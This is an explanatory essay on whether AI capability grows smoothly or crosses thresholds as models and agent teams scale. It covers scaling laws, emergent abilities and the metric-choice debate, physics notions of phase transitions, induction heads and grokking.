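# Smooth scaling or thresholds: what happens to AI capability as models grow and agents multiply

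## What is being scaled, and what would count as a change of regime

In artificial intelligence, scaling means adding parameters to a model, text to its training data, computing power, or copies of a finished model working on one job. Much of the industry's planning rests on the assumption, seldom stated, that a larger system is a proportionally larger version of a smaller one. On that assumption, planners can measure small systems and extend a line through the results to predict what a large one will do. The dispute is over whether and where that line bends or breaks.

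"Ten times more" can mean a model with ten times as many parameters, or ten copies of an existing model. Training the larger model sets all of its parameters afresh, so nobody knows in detail what it can do until somebody tests it. The ten copies have the same parameters and weaknesses as the original. They differ only in their instructions, in the random choices they make as they write, and in what they read from one another. Anything new about the group has to come from how the copies split the work and what passes between them. We can therefore learn little about groups from evidence that bigger models improve smoothly, or about bigger models from a failed group experiment.

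### The quantities

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its size is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, it contains. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of text, and training compute is the total arithmetic this takes. Loss is the average error of the predictions.

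A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to one of these quantities. A common form is L = E + A/N^α, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, E is the error that would remain however large the model grew, and A and α are fitted constants. The preprint *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) applies this formula to Pythia, a family of eight openly available models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the curve accounts for 99.94 per cent of the variation in their loss. Even when the curve fits this closely, improvement can be far from proportional to model size. If α were 0.1, for example, a model ten times larger would remove only about a fifth of the error above E.

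Computing power also matters after training. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out thousands of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before it answers, and researchers found that this made it far more capable. Computing power used at this stage is called test-time compute, and Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* treats large groups of agents as another way to use it. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, with tools, memory and feedback from its surroundings. The AI company Anthropic's definition, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, requires the agent to check its progress at each step against something outside itself, such as the output of a program it has just run. Two or more agents that work on one task and exchange messages or files make a multi-agent system. Ten agents use roughly ten times the test-time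 compute of one, so a gain from using a group may come entirely from the extra compute.

### Shapes of growth

The table shows how output would change under several simple rules as a team grows from one agent to n, with a single agent's output set at 1. The formulas are illustrations, and nobody has fitted them to data.

| Shape | Example of a rule | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlinear | n^1.38 | 24 | 575 |
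| Proportional | n | 10 | 100 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | n^0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | n^0.1 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₁₀ n | 2 | 3 |
| Saturating | 2 − 1/n | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Rising then falling | n·e^((1−n)/16) | 5.7 | 0.2 |

In the proportional case, n agents finish n times as fast as one. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University says in IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough* that this is possible if the task splits into simultaneous streams and somebody coordinates them correctly. If those conditions are only partly met, output may grow only as n^λ, with λ below 1. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, according to the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, quoted in Understanding AI; a plainer name is the parallel-work exponent. With this exponent, doubling the output takes 2^(1/λ) times as many agents. The futurist Ramez Naam calculates that this means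 4 times the input at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1. Under logarithmic growth, each multiplication of the team by the same factor adds the same amount of output, and under saturation the gain shrinks towards zero.

Forecasters disagree on which row to use. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues that assumes doubling effective research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times, with the level of the software held fixed. That corresponds to the exponent of 1.38 in the first row. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a broader criticism, that growth models allow for ideas getting harder to find but leave out how fast the ability to use many researchers at once improves.

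destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* describes growth that reverses in experiments at NTT Research and Harvard, where groups of agents improved up to a certain size and then split into camps. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that the best size was 16 agents in one of the tests, the Flag Game, where each agent sees part of a national flag and the group must agree on the country.

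The name of a curve's shape describes how it behaves when the number of agents is very large. In the table, the logarithmic team is well ahead of the power-law team with exponent 0.1, and it would stay ahead until both had more than ten billion agents, so an experiment with a hundred agents may be a poor guide to which rule holds for a billion. The shape also depends on what counts as output. According to Understanding AI, when Anthropic tested teams built on its model Claude Opus 5.5, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. The extra agents made the work much faster but added little to the result eventually reached.

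### When the rule itself changes

Every row of the table follows one rule at all sizes. Even when a team collapses at a hundred agents, the formula that described it at ten still holds. In a regime change, the rule linking scale to behaviour changes, so a trend fitted below some size fails above it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, call one version of this the breaking of scaling, where different sizes require different exponents. They also require that nobody has set the breaking point from outside. If teams stop improving at fifty agents because the server accepts only fifty connections, the kink is real, but we learn nothing about teams from it.

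"More Is Different" (1972), an essay by Philip Anderson, is the best-known statement of the idea that size alone can bring in new rules. Anderson, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, was writing against colleagues who thought that only the search for basic laws was fundamental science and that the rest was application. He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can work out from them what large collections of matter will do.

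Anderson's first example was the ammonia molecule, in which a nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms and slips through to the other side and back some thirty billion times a second. Over any ordinary period the molecule has no fixed side, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, nobody had observed flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule made by a living organism, with about 40 atoms, has a handedness and keeps it. The same laws govern all four molecules, but a chemist working with sugar has to treat its handedness as a fact. Anderson called this broken symmetry, and he found its sharpest forms in crystals, magnets and superconductors.

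People who cite the essay in debates about AI often read too much into it. Anderson did not claim that every large collection becomes different. Many properties simply add up, and McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, lists mass, volume and electric charge as examples. The change also need not be sudden. The flipping slows from one molecule to the next, and it doesn't stop at any particular number of atoms. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to refer to how a system can be described. An engineer can work with a fluid's pressure and flow and ignore its molecules, whether or not anything changed abruptly along the way. Anderson also allowed that there might be no useful parallel between the simplest physical cases and the truly complex cultural and biological ones. His essay therefore shows that language models and groups of agents could become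 different in this sense, but it provides no evidence that they have.

### Four things called a jump

In physics, a control parameter is the quantity an experimenter varies, such as temperature, and an order parameter is a quantity that is near zero in one regime and clearly above zero in the other. The standard illustration is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets ("spins") that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disrupts that alignment. Above a critical temperature, the up and down spins cancel, so the net magnetisation, which is the order parameter, is near zero. It rises as the grid cools below that temperature and most spins come to point the same way.

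A *steep but smooth curve* involves no change of regime. The steepness may come from the scoring. If a task counts as solved only when every step is right, steady progress on the steps can produce a sharp rise in the share of tasks solved. With ten steps per task, a system that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time solves 11 per cent of tasks. At 95 per cent per step it solves 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it solves 90 per cent.

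A *crossover* is a fast but continuous change between two regimes, and it stays smooth however large the system becomes. McKenzie gives glasses as an example of matter that acquires new properties this way.

A *phase transition* gets sharper as the system grows, and in an infinitely large system it becomes singular, meaning that some quantity jumps or grows without limit. When water boils, which is a first-order transition, its density jumps. In a continuous transition, the order parameter (the quantity that defines the transition) rises from zero without a jump, while the system's susceptibility, or sensitivity to small disturbances, grows without limit.

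A *true discontinuity* is a jump with no values in between, however finely you measure. In a finite system it usually comes from a rule someone wrote. For example, a round of the Flag Game ends early only when at least 85 per cent of the agents agree three times running, so a group stuck at 84 per cent has no consensus. A discontinuity also need not separate two different kinds of thing. McKenzie points out that density jumps when a liquid boils, but the same liquid can become a gas without any jump if it is taken through other pressures and temperatures.

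Strictly, no finite system has a phase transition. A finite grid of spins has finitely many arrangements, each contributing a term that varies smoothly with temperature, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. A sharp corner in the curve appears only in the limit of infinite size. A bar of iron has so many atoms that no instrument could detect the slight rounding of that corner, but a team of a hundred agents is nowhere near the limit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also relays a caution from Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, which makes "phase transition" a metaphor for a qualitative change rather than a literal thermodynamic term.

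### Telling them apart

The easiest test is to take measurements at more points along the scale. An "emergent ability" is one that is absent in smaller models and appears unpredicted in larger ones. In one much-cited case, accuracy on three-digit addition was 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Any of the four kinds of jump could have occurred within that thirteenfold gap. Measurements at different agent counts can be even sparser. After OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, its researcher Noam Brown said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. The company had not run that comparison because runs of this size cost too much.

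A second check is to change the metric. If a jump disappears when partial credit replaces all-or-nothing scoring, it was probably a steep but smooth curve. But a smooth loss curve cannot rule out a regime change in another measure. *Lying Is Just a Phase* finds no transition in Pythia's loss but claims one in the way different capabilities rise or fall together. The general point doesn't depend on whether that claim holds. Researchers therefore have to justify their choice of order parameter, and McKenzie observes that in physics finding the right one has often taken brilliant insight.

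Repeated runs matter because both averages and single runs can mislead. If every run jumps, but each at a slightly different point, the average rises gradually. A single run can also jump by chance, and the next may not. Near a first-order transition, the runs should fall into two separate clusters, which are visible only with many runs.

The most demanding test is whether the change sharpens as the system grows. This requires a measure of system size that is separate from the control parameter, but AI studies usually vary the number of model parameters or agents, which is itself the system's size. With agents, an experimenter could instead vary how much each one responds to the others, and repeat the experiment with ten, a hundred and a thousand agents.

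Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran a test of this kind on a small network. In grokking, a network first memorises its examples and only much later finds the general rule. The task was addition modulo a prime number p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. The control parameter was the share of all possible sums used in training, and the size was p. They rejected parameter count as a size because changing it changes the kind of model under study. Their order parameter, m, compared the variation in the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions with the variation along the rest.

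They trained the network 50 times at each of 10 training shares for each of 13 primes. The change became narrower as the prime p increased. They then computed a ratio that physicists use to locate transitions, U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where the brackets are averages over the 50 runs. The curves of U for different primes crossed near a training share of 0.39, as expected if the boundary is the same for all sizes. The variation between runs also peaked near the boundary, and a formula in which the peak keeps growing with p fitted better than one in which it levels off, as it would in a crossover. A follow-up with more closely spaced shares and primes up to 397 gave stronger evidence against a crossover, but put the point where the curves cross at about 0.42.

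The result is good evidence against a simple crossover, but Bi and colleagues compared the growing formula with only one that levels off. They also could not settle whether the transition is first-order or continuous. U turned negative at the largest primes, which hints at a first-order transition, but the runs did not fall into two clusters. "Size" here means the size of the task, and the network stayed the same throughout, so the finding does not extend to larger models or larger teams. The two sweeps took 9,800 training runs of a two-layer network, far more than any developer could do with a frontier model.

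## The case that larger models improve smoothly

People who hold this view start with loss, a model's error in predicting text, which they say falls along a predictable curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. They argue that abilities that seem to appear suddenly were growing all along, and that nobody noticed because the tests gave credit only for entirely correct answers. This second claim needs separate evidence because it is an explanation of other people's measurements, while the claim about loss is itself a measurement.

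### The loss curve

The first claim owes most to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Working mainly at OpenAI, they trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. They summarised the results in three formulas:

- L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076 for the number of parameters N
- L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095 for the number of training tokens D
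- L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050 for training compute C

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants, and each formula holds only while the other two resources are plentiful. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or half a billion. The trends held over about six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation at the upper end. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth fortyfold had little effect on the loss.

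The compute curve had a visible lump where the best network went from one layer to two, and Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer networks out of the fit. Far above the sizes they tested, the formulas conflict, because the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that this happens at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must fail at or before that point.

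Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first two terms are those of the Pythia curve, and the third adds a penalty for finite training. E stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team would have increased both by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments made during training shrink. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. As a test, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute budget as the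 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and it did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

Both teams found smooth curves, yet developers who followed the first team's results built models that were too large for their training data. A formula that fits well inside the measured range may still predict poorly outside it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows this with Hoffmann's own data. The formula fits the full set of runs well, but when the researchers fitted it to runs that used less compute and predicted the results of runs that used more, the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The same general form has also worked for models that refine a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits a formula of this kind to such models and reports exponents similar to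 those of ordinary models.

### What a smooth law costs

Performance can improve smoothly with scale and still require very large increases in compute. Toby Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. His figure matches Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.05, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2^20, or about 1.05 million. The leading AI figures Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei have credited the discovery of scaling laws with starting the present race to build larger systems, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). The curve has held over many orders of magnitude, but Ord argues that it shows very poor returns.

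Ord also describes press reports that OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. He thinks the curve bent there, though he adds that this is hard to measure and that not everyone agrees. But under the loss law with Kaplan's exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 per cent, so GPT-4.5 could have landed exactly on the curve and still disappointed OpenAI.

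Ord's figure treats all of the loss as removable. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor, the level below which loss cannot fall, might be a more meaningful measure. A small decrease in that distance, they thought, could bring a large improvement in quality. If the floor is 1.7, their rough guess, and a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.85, the total drops by 7.5 per cent but the removable loss drops by half. They also warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, much as a country's smooth economic growth does not show which inventions produced it. The second claim, that the jumps in ability come from scoring, therefore goes further than Kaplan and colleagues, who found the law, were willing to go.

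### How scoring can make a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named these jumps emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that many of them come from the researcher's choice of metric.

Their argument runs as follows. Suppose the loss per token on some task falls as a power law in model size. The chance p that the model gets a given token right is then e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. If the researcher gives a mark only when all L tokens of the answer are right, and errors are independent, the expected score is p^L. If the researcher instead counts wrong tokens, the expected count is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer the two methods give these results:

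| Chance each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected | Chance the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first row and the last, p rises by less than a quarter, while the share of perfect answers rises more than eightfold. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. If mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers come out perfect than p^10 would suggest, and the curve is less steep.

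The three-digit addition scores allow a rough check that Schaeffer's team did not run. Krakauer and colleagues give a score of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, which can be compared with the 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. In Schaeffer's model, the negative logarithm of the score is L times the loss per token, so this logarithm should fall as a power of model size. Its three values are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. The first two imply an exponent of about 0.78 and the last two about 0.93, so the points lie fairly close to one power law. Extrapolating from the two smaller models gives about 72 per cent for the largest, which scored 80 per cent.

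Three points chosen afterwards cannot settle much, but they suggest how a jump on one axis can be an ordinary trend on another. From 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, the loss on addition implied by these scores fell by a factor of about eleven, while Kaplan's parameter formula gives a fall of 18 per cent in general text loss. This is a difficulty for the smooth view, because even if progress on addition was smooth, nobody could have predicted its speed from the general loss curve.

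### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored whole answers, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump as models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each one, the improvement was gradual. With enough additional test questions, they found that every model in the family scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

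The rescoring is persuasive because only the scoring changed, while the models and their answers stayed the same. But the family had just four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, and smooth improvement between them is as much a guess as a sudden jump.

For other model families, the team had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Possible emergent abilities appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list, two metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the option the model rates most likely is correct and 0 otherwise. That percentage shows little on its own, because it would also be high if researchers simply used those two metrics most often.

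The more telling test used LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available. Schaeffer's team took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The result extends the argument to tasks that don't require a model to get a long answer right token by token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives to the correct option can rise steadily without improving its grade until that option becomes more probable than the alternatives.

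Chance may account for some of the rest. BIG-Bench allows so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few will show a jump by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, although the figures they give multiply to nearly 90,000.

In their last experiment, they set out to produce a jump through the choice of metric. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, an "ability" to rebuild images suddenly appeared. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. So the choice of metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump. This doesn't show that every jump reported in language models came from the metric, and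 they write that language models may still have emergent abilities and that some jumps may be genuine. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, used the bolder heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" in its article on the work.

A test with 100 questions cannot distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries from one that never succeeds. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers from a model until one passed, then used the number of attempts to estimate the model's chance of success. This let them rank small models that had looked equally incapable.

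Finer measurement removed the false zeros, but some tasks still improved faster than an ordinary power law allows. Hu and colleagues called this pattern accelerated emergence. They could fit a curve to these tasks but had not predicted it in advance, and they described their check of the proposed cause as superficial. They had not extended the work to models of 10 billion parameters or more, a size now considered small.

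### The bend of 2024

The best-known evidence of steady progress in current models is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, fits a single score to each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several of them. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to the website Globaia, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

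Epoch AI found that the best available score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It also calculated a linear rise of 14 points a year from September 2024, starting with the first reasoning models, early versions of OpenAI's o1.

This chart plots the index against time. It shows that the combined effect of changes in model size, data, training method and test-time compute has been steady for long stretches, with one bend. Developers may change all of these at once between one leading model and the next, so the chart cannot isolate the effect of size on capability.

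Since September 2024, models without the new kind of reasoning have gained 6 points a year, not far from the old rate of 8. The old trend seems to have continued for these models, while models with the new reasoning improved faster and took the lead. The bend therefore looks like the result of developers finding something else to scale. A break of that kind doesn't meet Krakauer and colleagues' condition that a regime change must not be imposed from outside, and it is poor evidence that size itself brought in a new rule.

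The dates leave some doubt even about this. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models came out, and Epoch says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with their rise and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A second measure, the testing organisation METR's estimate of the length of task that models complete half the time, accelerated in October 2024. Epoch's scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the 90 per cent range for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, so nobody can date the acceleration to a particular month.

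The cause of the bend may hardly matter to a planner. A forecast that extended the 8-point trend from April 2024 would have been about 14 points too low two years later. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. The trend was smooth both before and after the bend, and its earlier smoothness did not indicate that a bend was coming.

An index of this kind can also look smooth when its component tests do not. Suppose an index averages forty tests, and models fail each test completely below some size and pass it completely above that size. If the forty sizes are spread evenly along the scale, the average climbs in steps of 2.5 points and looks nearly smooth. If twenty of the tests jumped at the same size, the average would jump by 50 points. A steady index is therefore evidence against many abilities appearing together, but it does not show whether single abilities appear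 suddenly.

Progress also looks like a straight line partly because of the choice of scale. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in METR's measure, it first took the logarithm of task length, which is a reasonable choice because it makes the trend roughly straight.

### The answer people want

The usual objection to partial-credit metrics such as edit distance is that people want the exact answer on many tasks, so a jump in exact answers is a jump in the performance they care about. Wei gives the example of 15 + 23 in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help test whether a model can add.

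This is right about usefulness. To a bookkeeper, a model with p at 0.80 and one with p at 0.99 are different tools, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people prefer. But the explanation still holds, because an engineer who had tracked p would have seen steady improvement throughout. The p a model needs to be useful also rises with the length of the job, so there is no particular size at which it "acquires" arithmetic. With a hundred tokens to get right, a p of 0.99 gives only a 37 per cent chance of a correct answer, and the model needs 0.999 to reach 90 per cent.

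The objection is harder to answer when nobody named the smooth metric beforehand. Schaeffer's team chose edit distance after others had reported the jumps. If defenders of smoothness can look for a new metric each time a jump appears, they will often find one that improves smoothly, and their claim becomes difficult to refute. Wei says a smooth metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence of such a metric when he wrote.

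A task on which performance jumps even without all-or-nothing marking could still refute the case for smooth improvement, and Wei offers a candidate. When models convert words into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On another of his plots, several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. All-or-nothing marking cannot explain either result.

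## The case that larger models cross thresholds

If scoring cannot account for every jump, some abilities may really be missing below a certain scale. Wei and colleagues made this claim about abilities they called emergent. Models perform near chance on these abilities up to some scale, then well above chance beyond it.

Their first example was few-shot arithmetic, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems and the model must solve a new one without further training. The test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations, five times the compute. Even for GPT-3 alone, accounts differ on where the jump occurs. Wei's team put it at 13 billion parameters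 for three-digit addition, where GPT-3 got 8 per cent right. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a post about the same work, describes GPT-3's addition curve as flat up to 13 billion parameters and jumping after that.

The table of emergent abilities in the 2022 paper has 23 entries, one of which stands for many BIG-Bench tasks. Wei's longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, has 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 7 results from individual papers and 12 prompting or training techniques. The total overstates the number of separate discoveries, because 44 of the MMLU subjects emerge in the same model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and a single underlying improvement could have lifted all of them.

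The techniques are harder for defenders of smooth scaling to explain. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and it helped only at about 68 billion. A scoring rule that stretches the scale can exaggerate an improvement, but it can't make a decline look like one. Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had proposed.

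However, the scale at which an ability appears depends on how developers build the model as well as on the ability. Other researchers soon got instruction tuning to work at 11 billion parameters and then at 1.3 billion. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not, perhaps because of better training data. Wei's team also found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, as small models grew, they assigned steadily more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. That supports part of the smooth view, though the team points out that it did not let them predict where the scores would rise.

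### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked for abrupt change inside the networks, where test scores matter less. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention heads, components that let the processing of one token draw on earlier ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached another "Mrs". Treating each word as one token, the mechanism works as follows:

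1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the new "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for positions that carry this information and finds "Dursley".
3. The later head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The later head is called an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, and it needs at least two layers because it uses the output of the first head.

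Olsson's team, most of them at Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of what it has already read, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (units of loss). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Some predictions got worse, such as when a text mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice and then introduced "Mrs Potter", and the model wrongly predicted a third "Dursley".

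The measure is loss itself, so all-or-nothing marking can't produce this result. The change never appeared in ordinary one-layer models. When the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of both heads, the change appeared in one-layer models too, and came earlier than before in deeper models. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The team did not remove heads from its large models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, so in those models some other change could have produced both the heads and the learning.

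Later experiments have strengthened the causal case in small networks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), transformers on a labelling task first learned to guess between the two labels in the context. Their loss then fell suddenly to near zero as induction circuits formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a small transformer had 19 trainable numbers, three of which grew large during training and formed an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed just as well and slightly sooner. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, notes that the early-layer head develops before the induction head. This order may explain the suddenness, since the model can't use the two heads to continue a pattern until both exist.

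Induction heads are good evidence that models cross a threshold during training, but poor evidence that they cross one as they get larger. The gain was about 0.4 nats across many model sizes, and large models achieved it within the first 1 or 2 per cent of their training. The only size threshold is the step from one layer to two, which may also explain the lump that Kaplan and colleagues saw at that step in their compute curve.

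### What changes before a network groks

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples long before it learns the general rule. Its accuracy on new problems can stay near chance for thousands of rounds of training and then rise to nearly 100 per cent. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing before its accuracy rose. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

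The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum modulo 113. The network used five values of k, which Nanda's team called its key frequencies.

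Once they knew this, they could measure how far the mechanism had developed at any earlier moment. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies contribute to the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. The two measures divide training into three phases:

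| Phase | Rounds of training | Ordinary loss | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls on training examples, stays high on new ones | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat on both | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on new examples | Restricted loss keeps falling as the network sheds what it memorised |

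The ordinary curves stayed flat for 8,000 rounds while the network was building the general method. Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking is a gradual strengthening of that method followed by the removal of memorised answers, rather than a sudden shift. Their conclusion doesn't contradict the finite-size test by Bi and colleagues, because that test compared training sets of different sizes, while Nanda's team followed one training set through time.

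This is weaker evidence for the smooth view than it might seem. Nanda's team had to analyze the trained network before they knew what to measure, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, confirms that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots. It also describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated these measures most completely. Anyone watching a new ability form in a frontier model would not yet have a completed mechanism from which to derive a measure.

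### Abilities that start below a certain loss

Induction heads form, and grokking occurs, at particular points in training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines whether size itself matters. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave each model 12 tests and plotted its scores against its loss. Models of different sizes with the same loss got nearly the same scores.

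On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. A line fitted to the flat part would have predicted no progress, so this is a regime change in the sense used here, even though the scores rose gradually.

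Du's team also checked whether the scoring method had produced the bend. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the bend remained. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps, began to improve before the threshold. Du's team reply that an improving Brier score does not always mean the model has got better at the task.

A small calculation supports them. For a question with four options, their version of the score adds up the squared errors on all four probabilities, so lower is better. A model that puts 70 per cent on a randomly chosen option and 10 per cent on each of the others averages 1.02, while one that puts 25 per cent on every option scores 0.75. The second model scores better only because it is less confident, since neither identifies the right answer better than chance. Part of the early improvement could therefore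 come from models learning to spread their probabilities more evenly. Du's team reports no such check for the mathematics problems, which it marked by exact match, so the scoring explanation remains possible there.

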